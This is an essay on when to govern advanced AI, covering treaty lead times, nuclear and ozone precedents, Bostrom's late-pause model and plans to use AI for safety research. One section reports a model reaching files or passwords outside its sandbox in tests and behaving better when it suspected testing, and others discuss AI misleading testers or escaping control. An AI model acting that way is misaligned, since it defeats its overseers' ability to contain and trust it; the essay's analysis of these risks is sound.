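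In nuclear power and aviation, by contrast, serious accidents are too rare and complicated for anyone to predict in detail. Regulators managed the risk anyway, because there were few sites or designs to watch, competent organisations ran them, and almost nobody opposed strict safety rules in principle. Engineers could therefore add several layers of protection without knowing which failure they were guarding against. This degree of control made up for the limited knowledge, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate AI before understanding it fully.

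Parson lists AI as a hard case, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Each term covers so many activities that a law aimed at the whole category is likely to restrict harmless ones, miss dangerous ones, or become useless after a small change in method. The harm also depends on how people choose to use the technology, which they may not know until they have it. Generative AI has fitted this pattern so far. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

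But the most advanced models are more like nuclear power stations than AI in general is. A small number of companies train them, in very large data centres, and researchers can test them before release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a system of rules for all AI is probably not possible at present, because AI has so many uses and small developers soon acquire the same abilities as large ones, but that rules for the most advanced systems are achievable.

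There is probably a middle period for those systems, and the world is probably in it. It is less favorable than the one for nuclear power because companies and governments do not agree that strict control is necessary. It also ends at different times for different abilities. A government can regulate the three or four companies that first build a model able to design viruses, but this will be much harder once hundreds of groups can build one.

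It is less clear how quickly AI as a whole becomes entrenched. Anthony Aguirre predicts in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that as AI spreads over the next decade, regulating powerful systems will become both harder and more necessary. Collingridge's warning signs that a technology would be hard to change, as listed by Genus and Stirling, are long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Data centres have all four, but a trained model has fewer, because its developer can retrain or replace it within months. Society may therefore find it easier to change how AI systems behave than to do without the industry that makes them.

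### Lead times

Some measures take so long that governments have to begin well before they are needed. The calculation is simple:

latest safe starting date = date of arrival − time the measure takes

In February 2023, Glenn wrote that ratifying a treaty on AGI and setting up a body to enforce it might take ten, twenty or more years, and that some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty years. On those estimates, work on a treaty that took ten years had to start between 2023 and 2033, depending on when AGI arrived, so there was still time, though not much if AGI came early. Work on one that took twenty years had to start between 2013 and 2023.

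By May 2026, Glenn expected self-improving AGI, his middle stage, in two to five years. This forecast is comparable to his 2023 one because his definition of AGI then already included rewriting its own code. In just over three years, the expected date had moved five to twelve years earlier, and he had given no reason to think that diplomats were working any faster.

Other forecasts leave more time. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written with RAND Europe and several universities, says that AI could plausibly match people in most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The table gives the latest safe date to start a measure, depending on how long it takes.

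| Forecast | Arrival | 20-year measure | 10-year measure | 4-year measure | 1-year measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn, 2023 | 2033–2043 | 2013–2023 | 2023–2033 | 2029–2039 | 2032–2042 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2030–2040 | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 2026–2036 | 2029–2039 |
| Glenn, 2026 | 2028–2031 | 2008–2011 | 2018–2021 | 2024–2027 | 2027–2030 |

By Glenn's latest figures, a treaty begun now would come too late. If negotiations started in December 2026 and took ten years, they would end five and a half to eight and a half years after self-improving AGI arrived. Glenn still wants national licensing and a UN agency in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet, and he has written that political leaders would have to act faster than anyone has ever seen.

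The calculation that made a treaty urgent in 2023 thus makes starting one in 2026 look futile. There are two good reasons to start anyway. First, forecasts may be wrong. If there is a 25% chance that self-improving AGI is more than ten years away, a treaty that takes ten years has up to a 25% chance of being ready in time. Second, a treaty that comes into force after AGI could still do some good. But Glenn cannot easily use this second reason, because it assumes that late action can work, and he warns that attempts to regulate AGI may be irrelevant once it is all over the internet.

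It follows more directly that governments should first do the things that take a year or two. The Centre for Future Generations proposes one of the quickest, a report on preparing for AGI that a senior figure would write for the European Commission within months. But a report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, and most quick measures have a similar weakness. A licensing law in one country, for example, can take effect sooner than a treaty, but it does not bind developers elsewhere. Any measure that delays AGI has an additional benefit here, because a two-year delay makes every date in the table two years later.

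### How long past agreements took

Glenn's estimate of ten or twenty years is reasonable given the history of arms control and environmental treaties, but the figure depends heavily on which event is counted as the start. The nuclear dates below are from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

| Agreement | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | US proposal, December 1953 | Agency founded, July 1957 | About 3½ years |
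| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | In force, March 1970 | About 11½ years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First US draft, August 1965 | In force, March 1970 | About 4½ years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Discovery of the danger, 1974 | In force, January 1989 | About 14½ years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | In force, January 1989 | Just under 4 years |

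Once the main powers were seriously negotiating, each agreement took about four years. Much of the remaining time passed before those powers wanted an agreement. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister who proposed limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, made little headway until John F. Kennedy replaced Dwight Eisenhower as president in 1961, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*.

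If the United States and China both wanted a treaty on AGI today, the same pace would bring it into force between mid-2030 and mid-2031, at the very end of Glenn's range. Without their support, the main benefit of starting early is having a text ready when they change their minds. This helped in the nuclear case, where the Irish proposal became the basis of the treaty, but it is a smaller benefit than the lead-time argument implies.

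The Baruch Plan is the closest historical parallel to what Glenn wants, because it tried to put a dangerous technology under international control while only one country had it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how it failed. In March 1946, a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a UN authority control all the world's material for making atomic bombs. The United States would hand over its own weapons in stages. In June, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made his negotiator, presented a harsher version. It would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans went on making bombs. The Soviet Union answered that countries should first destroy all existing bombs, which only the Americans had. The talks had failed by December.

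*you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 closed the window for a central atomic authority. Zaidi and Dafoe's account suggests it was hardly ever open. They think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his country's survival, and he had already committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials also wanted to keep their monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances might have made agreement possible, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe and Asia.

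Acting early was therefore not enough. The people who drew up these plans understood the danger quite well, and only one country had the weapon, but neither side would accept the risk of trusting the other. A treaty on AGI would meet the same obstacle and others. Private companies are developing AI, and inspectors would find it harder to check than a uranium mine. Zaidi and Dafoe also see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful to an army. By contrast, a country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from another thousand warheads.

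The same history shows that forecasts of how long a lead will last can be badly wrong. In 1944, two senior American science advisers said that other countries could catch up within about four years. The US military was more confident, and one of its war plans assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. It ended in 1949. Anyone who had relied on the military's estimate to decide how long an agreement could safely wait would have started far too late.

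Belief in a closing window can be dangerous. While only America had nuclear weapons, several generals and journalists argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had them too. According to someone who heard him speak, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was known as a pacifist, said America should launch a nuclear attack first because it would be too late once the Soviet Union had the bomb. The Soviet Union got the bomb, and the two countries avoided nuclear war for the rest of the century. They may have been lucky, but Russell was wrong to predict that waiting would certainly lead to a far worse war.

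The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what governments can still do when they act late. By the time it came into force, five countries had tested nuclear weapons and the arms race was far worse than people had feared in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Nobody could undo that, so the negotiators tried to stop more countries from getting weapons. In 1963 Kennedy had worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, although nearly 30 could build them. The treaty was not the only cause, since many countries had other reasons not to build a bomb, but late action seems to have achieved something substantial after early action had failed.

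The ozone layer is a harder case for Glenn. Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, for decades before two chemists discovered in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 still required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it, though by Collingridge's reasoning it should have been too late. It helped the negotiators that a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, and that the ozone layer slowly repairs itself once people stop damaging it.

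AI may have neither advantage. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and nobody has suggested a substitute for general AI with the same military benefits. Parson also warns that regulators can safely lag behind only when there is no sudden or irreversible collapse. If an AI took over, nobody would have fifteen years to respond. Late action would work better against harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on AI, at least while the people harmed can still influence their governments.

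Governments' control over a technology can also increase with time. Support for a world atomic authority rose sharply after Hiroshima, and the United Nations set up a commission on the subject within six months. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts how proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme were taken seriously in those years because the bomb's effects were so spectacular. A bad but survivable AI accident could similarly build support for controlling AI. Relying on such an accident would be a mistake, since the first serious one might not be survivable, but governments may still have more power to act later than they have now.

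### Are early rules premature?

Glenn reports that critics consider proposals for new AI panels, funds or agencies premature, because nobody has established what existing UN agencies cannot do about AI. Early rules could also block innovations that would do a great deal of good.

Glenn calls this short-sighted. He replies that licensing systems and a UN agency might take years to create, and that nothing will stop innovation in the meantime. He adds that people have known about global warming for decades but haven't built an international system that can reverse it.

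This responds well to the worry that talks will hold up research next year, but poorly to the claim that nobody knows what rules to write. If governments spend ten years negotiating the wrong rules, they gain nothing by starting early, and the nearsightedness Ord described makes this a real possibility. The comparison with global warming is not much help, because scientists understood the basic cause of warming long before governments acted. The problem there was a lack of control, whereas the critics' complaint about AI is a lack of knowledge.

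*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers a better defence of acting on poor information. In a system where many parts affect one another, harm can spread so fast that a well-informed response comes too late. If thousands of investors used the same automated trading tool, for example, a fault in it could spread through the markets before a regulator had finished studying it. A cruder rule, adopted sooner, might have prevented the damage. On this view, the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates, whereas officials usually assume it gets stronger.

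Much depends on whether people can change an early rule that turns out to be wrong. As an invented example, suppose a rule written now has an 80% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 40% chance of addressing the real danger, while one written in five years would have a 30% chance of adoption and an 80% chance of addressing the danger. The early rule has a 32% chance of success and the later one 24%. If regulators also have a 50% chance of fixing the early rule when it misses the danger after adoption, its chance of success rises to 56%. Being able to revise a rule can therefore matter more than getting it right the first time.

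Collingridge drew much the same lesson from his dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he never thought it was insurmountable. He wanted people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they would discover quickly and could correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling describe several ways he suggested to do this, such as keeping more than one technical option available, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and avoiding large, unrecoverable costs. A government following this advice would focus less on predicting what AI will do and more on avoiding dependence on a single supplier or design.

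Many small units might be easier to correct, but regulators can inspect a handful of AI companies more easily than several hundred. Collingridge's advice therefore conflicts with the concentration that Parson thinks made nuclear power and aviation safe. Diversity matters more when the danger is that people come to rely on one bad system, but concentration matters more when they need to stop anyone from building a catastrophic one.

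Parson would accept some excessive control in return for safety, provided that regulators could tighten, loosen or redirect it as they learned more. He acknowledges that changing rules this quickly requires giving technical experts the authority to do so, which leaves less for elected legislatures to decide. Rules can also become entrenched, because a company that has spent heavily on complying with one may lobby to keep it as a barrier to new competitors.

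These arguments favour narrow, adjustable rules over a complete code for AGI. A government does not need to know how a superintelligence would think in order to require companies to report dangerous test results, and it can change the list of tests every year. Several entries on Glenn's list of initial conditions, such as keeping records during development, would be useful even if predictions about AGI turned out to be very wrong. Others, such as an off-switch that an AGI cannot disable, depend much more on the design of a system that nobody has seen.

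### Do early commitments last?

An early measure also has to last until people need it. If a company has a 20% chance each year of abandoning a promise, the promise has only a 33% chance of lasting five years. Acting too early is therefore also risky, because the protection may be gone before the danger arrives.

In 2023, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures were not good enough for them. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful companies carried on. Critics cite this decision in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

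That may be true, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023. The difference was that the company now had more to lose by keeping its promise. When the dangerous models were years away, promising to pause carried little risk and improved the company's reputation. As they came closer, a pause would have meant losing customers, staff and influence to its rivals. Collingridge had named competition as one of the things that stop people from changing a technology's course, and here it also stopped a company from keeping to a course it had already chosen.

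This weakens the claim that early action is easier. Some early commitments are easy to obtain because they do not yet require anything. A fair comparison would count only commitments that still hold once they become burdensome. One company's broken promise cannot establish how many will, but it does suggest that a promise to act alone is a poor way to prepare for a race.

Treaties have done better when each member's restraint depends on that of the others and inspectors can check it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than 56 years. In 1995 its members chose to extend it indefinitely rather than for a limited period, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But a treaty doesn't guarantee that its members will stay. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years, and a treaty with Russia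 on intermediate-range missiles after about 32.

A law is harder to abandon than a company's promise and quicker to make than a treaty. It would also bind competitors in the same country, though not those abroad, and so remove part of Anthropic's reason for changing its mind.

### Correcting models that already exist

The fourth premise is easier to test on AI models than on treaties, because developers already find faults in general-purpose models and try to fix them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which makes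 the improvement harder to interpret, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would also get a low figure.

Even with that doubt, the result counts against the idea that people lose the ability to correct AI as soon as it becomes general. Mythos 5 was a very capable general-purpose model, and its developer replaced it with one that behaved much better in the same kind of test. The developer also learned about the fault from the finished model, and nobody could have measured it in 2023. Glenn's argument tends to leave out this advantage of acting afterwards.

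It is much weaker evidence about later systems. A 3.1% failure rate is low enough for many purposes, but if the scenarios were independent, a model with that rate would still have about a 96% chance of overstepping its limits at least once in 100 scenarios. When the worst result is a misused password, the developer can find the fault and try again, but cutting the failure rate by 90% would not be enough if one failure could let an AI copy itself beyond anyone's reach.

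The method also depends on conditions that may not last. Mythos 5 could not stop Anthropic from testing it, switching it off and training a successor. Glenn warns that self-improving AGI might be impossible to turn off unless governments regulate it first. By this account, easy correction could end when AGI starts improving itself, rather than when general AI first arrives. It ends much sooner for models released for download. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within a day, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

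## Other views of when action counts most

Developers can measure an AI's faults, and fix some of them, only once they have built it. The best time to reduce risk may therefore come later than Glenn thinks, after AGI exists but before its developers release it. Other researchers place the best time earlier, while weaker AI is changing the economy or the way people learn and make decisions.

### Bostrom's model of a late pause

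In February 2026, Bostrom argued for the later date. His calculation counts only people alive now, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence would improve medicine enough to keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch it today or never, launching would give people more expected years of life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

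People may be able to wait, though, while safety research lowers x. For a launch t years from now, Bostrom calculates the expected years of life as

(1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − pe^(−rt)) × 1,400

Here m is the yearly death rate, p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which research reduces that chance. The first term is the number of years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at launch by the chance that the launch is safe and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

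Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% chance of death, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. By this formula, the best wait is about nine years for someone with 40 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Someone with only nine years left would gain most from a launch today, despite the risk. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He thinks that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure.

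The formula assumes that research reduces the danger at a steady rate, which Bostrom thinks unlikely. He therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, which lasts from now until someone has an AGI ready to deploy, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess how well their methods will carry over. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment, when researchers can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for failures, adjust it, and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects progress in this phase to be fast at first and then slow as researchers use up the easier ideas, so he splits the pause into four stages.

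| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in danger | Waiting is worthwhile until danger is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 2.5% |
| 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 31% or 20% |
| 2d: very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Over 40% |

The lengths and rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and the last column follows from the launch dates he reports for different starting risks. Waiting always has a downside in the model, because about 2.5% of people die each year and Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually. While the danger is falling by 70% a year, waiting is still worthwhile until very little danger remains. Once the danger is falling by only 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the danger is above around 31%.

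Two other assumptions affect the results. A year of life after AGI counts as twice as good as a year now, which favours an earlier launch. Each extra year also counts for somewhat less than the one before, which makes people more careful with the life they have.

The next table shows the best length of pause in three of Bostrom's eight scenarios. In all three, the danger falls by 10% a year during stage 2c and during any time before AGI.

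| When AGI becomes available | 5% danger if launched today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| In 20 years | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

If the danger starts at 50% and AGI is five years away, research before AGI lowers the danger to 29.5%. The first 3.6 months of the pause lower it to 20.6%, and the following year lowers it to 15.4%. After that, research reduces the danger by only a tenth a year, which is too slow to justify more waiting, so AGI is launched. If AGI were available now, 1.3 years of pausing would lower the danger only to 26.1%. The slower research would then still be worth waiting for, and AGI would be launched after 4.1 years with a danger of about 19.5%.

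Most people would find it shocking to stop at a 15% chance of killing everyone. It seems reasonable in the model because the survivors would gain so many years, and because the model doesn't count people who might be born later.

### Hurrying towards AGI

Bostrom wants developers to reach AGI quickly and then slow down, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his scenarios, the first 1.3 years of a pause after reaching AGI cut the danger by almost half. Before AGI, when the danger falls by a tenth a year, the same reduction would take about six years.

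He therefore also considers what happens if people can shorten Phase 1. In the example with a 50% danger and AGI due in five years, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and pause for 4.1 years before launch, which would otherwise come 6.3 years from now.

But that plan raises the extinction risk at launch from 15.4% to about 19.5%. If people hurried to AGI and still waited the full 6.3 years, the risk would be 15.4% again, because research in the third stage of the pause proceeds at the same rate as research before AGI. In this example, hurrying gives people a better chance of living to see the launch but doesn't make the launch safer. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would agree with Bostrom about the pause but would have no reason to hurry.

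Hurrying to build AGI does reduce the danger if something else fixes the launch date. Suppose competition will force a launch in 1.3 years whatever anyone does. If AGI exists today and researchers spend that time studying it, the danger falls from 50% to 26%. If AGI arrives only at the end, the danger is still 44%. A company might use this argument to justify racing ahead, but racing could also make its competitors launch sooner.

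A change in the death rate during the pause usually has only a modest effect on how long the pause should last. If early AI systems doubled the death rate, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, the best pause in the five-year example would stay at 1.3 years with a 50% danger and shrink from 3 years to 1.3 with an 80% danger. If medicine instead reduced the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after AGI, the best pause with a 50% danger would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1, a larger change than in most of the cases he considers.

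Bostrom also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its real danger. Decision-makers don't know at first whether that danger is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average danger at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI is available now, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the danger slightly, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. In both scenarios, people do better in the model by deciding in advance how to respond to test results than by setting a launch date. This only helps if whoever is in charge is willing to delay when a system fails.

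### Replies to Bostrom

Many of Bostrom's readers objected to his counting only living people, especially since much of his earlier work concerned the far future. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom can always disown the conclusion by saying he was only exploring where one moral perspective leads. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis before the one that includes future generations.

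Häggström also argues that the model measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks anyone planning to launch a superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

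Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argued on LessWrong that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world to carry on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

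Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the perspective as a complete view. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible mixture, and that philosophers can reasonably study one part at a time. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on services for people alive now than on storing nuclear waste safely. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

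In another commenter's version of Bostrom's simplest model, a fairly small concern for people not yet born lengthens the wait before launch from months to about a decade. If the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months is best for living people and gives them about 1,120 expected years of life. If they were willing to give up 10% of those years for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years. They could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the danger at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

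A different objection started from a footnote in which Bostrom says the danger can be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that plan monstrous. Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, that using it to judge which risks are acceptable would be misleading, and that his later models account for some of what it leaves out.

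Some commenters wanted more attention to other ways of extending life, such as better medicine or freezing people for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify waiting longer. He thought weaker AI might speed up medical research, and saw this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

These moral objections are strong, but they mostly concern how long to pause and whether to hurry. Whether research makes faster progress once AGI exists is a factual question, and the answer matters as much to people who care about the next million years as to people who care only about themselves. The long-term group would also want to use the burst of progress, and then keep waiting. Bostrom noted in the paper that, if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile.

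Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a late pause of that kind. According to Rodriguez and Cox, his Plan A calls for a pause in the mid-2030s, once AI can outdo top human experts. The pause could last indefinitely if nobody had learned to align the AI. Kokotajlo thinks people can probably solve the alignment problem, but not in three months, which is about as long as Bostrom's first stage lasts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposal would need an international deal and a "verified slowdown".

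### Can anyone use the late window?

Bostrom's numbers for the burst of progress are guesses. There is some reason to expect a burst, since Anthropic needed only five months to make Claude much less likely to step outside its permitted area. But researchers already knew how to detect that fault, and a lower failure rate in a test doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe. If there is no burst, a year of research after AGI is worth no more than a year before it, so there is no late window.

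In the model, AGI is also harmless until somebody launches it. An AI that could escape from its developer's computers, or mislead the people testing it, would be dangerous during the pause. Bostrom's advice to get the system early and study it carefully makes sense only if developers can contain it safely during that study. They also have to notice that they have reached AGI, which may be difficult if it arrives through small improvements. Bostrom recognises that deployment may be gradual, but he expects the same considerations to apply.

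The pause also requires someone with the power to choose it. Bostrom thinks that technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, but that company leaders or governments may have more control over what happens next. A leading developer could use its lead to work on safety. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead lasts only a few months. Four months would be enough for the first stage, which cuts the danger by 30%. Completing the second stage would take another year, and the leader would probably need its rivals to wait too.

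An agreement to wait might take years to negotiate, as the nuclear and ozone treaties did. So even people who accept Bostrom's view of when safety research works best have to do much of the political work before AGI, as Glenn wants. Bostrom warns that a pause could do more harm than good if it comes too early or if governments design it badly.

### Using early AI for safety research

Part of the burst Bostrom expects would come from AI doing safety research itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), all the major AI companies are counting on this, and intend to use AI to work out how to make AI safe when it becomes powerful enough to be really dangerous. Cotra spent years studying AI and funding safety research, and now works at METR, which tests what AI models can do.

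Cotra would like early AI systems to help people control and align the next generation, which would then help with the one after that. Cotra knows that the plan sounds crazy but thinks its basic principle is sensible. Cars made it easier for criminals to get away, but police officers drive cars too. Computers made hacking possible, and people now use computers to detect it.

Joe Carlsmith set out a similar plan in the essay *AI for AI safety* (2025). It depends on what he calls a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to speed up safety work enormously but people can still prevent it from taking control. This window has a definite beginning and end, but it might never open, because an AI could learn to evade its developers before it learned to do useful alignment research.

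If the window opens, it may close quickly. Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra in October 2025, reports that she thinks there could be a year or less between the automation of AI research and the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody can control. In the interview, she also mentioned two years and six years as possibilities. The difference matters because some safety research has to proceed in stages. If AI worked ten times as fast as people, it could finish ten one-year stages in a year, provided no stage had to wait for a slow experiment or a human decision.

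Companies would also have to give the work enough resources just when they most wanted to use them for something else. None has committed a particular share of its AI labour to safety. If a company's AI did as much research as 10,000 people, assigning a tenth of that to safety would produce 1,000 researcher-years of safety work in a year, which is a lot. But the other 9,000 would go into making AI more powerful, which would bring the end of the window closer. Cotra wants companies to redirect labour to defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as to alignment, so the safety share would have to cover several large projects.

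The hardest condition to meet is that people must know whether the AI's work is good. Cotra says in the 80,000 Hours interview that checking everything slows the research down, but that if people stop checking, they give the AI the power to take over. An AI with its own aims could do excellent work on faults that people can measure and subtly bad work on the ones they can't.

People outside the companies also need to know when this period begins. Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, even for models they have not released, because an AI could speed up research inside a company before the public knew it existed. She would also like to know how many code changes AI both writes and reviews. A company that lets AI do both is trusting it more than one that has people review every change. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster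 than before, but Cotra warns that it would come very late.

The value of safety research done now depends largely on how it combines with the research AI does later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post on LessWrong, describes the attitude that current work is hardly worthwhile because AI will soon do most of the research. The post suggests that this attitude may reflect a lack of ideas, but acknowledges that the reasoning has some logic. If people do 500 researcher-years of work and AI later adds 50,000, the human contribution is about 1% of the total. But if the early work teaches people how to check AI research, and so doubles the amount they can safely use, it adds as much as the AI would have achieved without it.

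### What AI safety researchers can do so far

Two studies from August 2026 give the plan its first real test, and their results point in different directions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This shows that AI can already do useful safety research while people can still shut it down and start again.

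But the researchers had the agents work on failures that people had already identified and could measure. An agent could try a method, look at the score and try another. Nobody can measure whether an AI much more capable than people will behave well in a situation it has never met. Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether AI can judge research ideas by asking models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

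The test has only 92 pairs, so chance alone can easily move a score by ten percentage points in either direction, and the rerun does not prove that newer models are worse. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals will work. Still, models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming by November, and the rerun showed no sign of a similar improvement.

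Carlsmith anticipated this difference in another 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He expected research that produces experimental results to be easier to check than research that consists mainly of concepts and arguments. On present evidence, a company could sensibly use AI to remove known faults from its models, but relying on AI to decide which faults to look for would be a large risk. People can prepare now by developing better ways to check research and by finding more faults that AI can measure. That work is most useful if they finish it before the window opens.

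### Changes that come before AGI

Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oly Sourbut argue in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that people pay too much attention to AGI and too little to what AI may change first. They say early changes will affect who holds power, what tools people have and how people think about AI, so a plan that assumes today's world may be useless by the time AGI arrives.

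They compare three possible paths. On the first, which they call a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Governments and companies still look much as they do today, so people can plan for them in some detail. The most useful work is to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to arrange a coordinated slowdown. Most other problems can wait, because a safe superintelligence could help solve them.

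People would have much more warning in a turbocharged economy, where AI takes on larger and larger tasks, research speeds up but still needs people, and society learns by trial and error how to manage AI agents. Some people would become enormously rich while many others lost their jobs. By the time anyone builds AGI, different groups may be in power and voters may care intensely about AI. The country might be richer, wiser and more willing to pay for safety, or it might be in turmoil, with a few people making important decisions in secret. The suggestion is therefore to work on legal and technical rules for AI agents and on keeping power reasonably balanced.

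On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, judge what is true and reach agreements. According to the paper, these changes are easy to overlook when people concentrate on AGI. AI works in the background of search engines and social platforms, and increasingly determines what people see and trust. If this went well, leaders would understand their situation better than anyone can today, and agreements that now look hopeless might become possible. If it went badly, AI assistants would mislead millions of people just as they faced their hardest decisions. Someone who expected this path would put less effort into plans that depend on how governments make decisions now.

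Vaintrob and her co-authors give two main reasons why work on the early changes may achieve more than work on later ones. First, people have to prepare for the early changes before they happen, but can still prepare for the later ones afterwards, when more people will probably be working on AI and AI itself may eventually do vast amounts of the work. Second, people can predict near changes better than distant ones, so they waste less effort on the wrong thing.

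Cotton-Barratt used much the same reasoning in 2015 to argue for preparing for AI that arrives soon. He assumed that each extra year of work on a problem matters less as the total grows, which can strongly favor problems that will receive less work. As an invented example, suppose a change in how people get information receives 1,000 researcher-years of work in total, while AGI safety eventually receives a million, mostly from AI. One more year is then a thousand times more likely to solve the first problem than the second. Working on the first is the better use of that year unless solving it is worth less than a thousandth as much as solving the second.

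That example counts a year of AI labour as equal to a year of human labour. The results from *TASTE* cast doubt on this for research that is hard to check. If AI can do little of that research, AGI safety will receive much less useful work than the million years in the example, and people who can do that research have a stronger reason to keep doing it.

### Should people focus on AGI alone?

Someone might accept all this and still argue that people should focus on AGI because it matters most. Forethought treats that argument as a bet on the silent path. The bet makes sense if AGI will arrive before other kinds of AI have had time to change much, or if people working on safety can do an unusual amount of good in that case because so few others are prepared.

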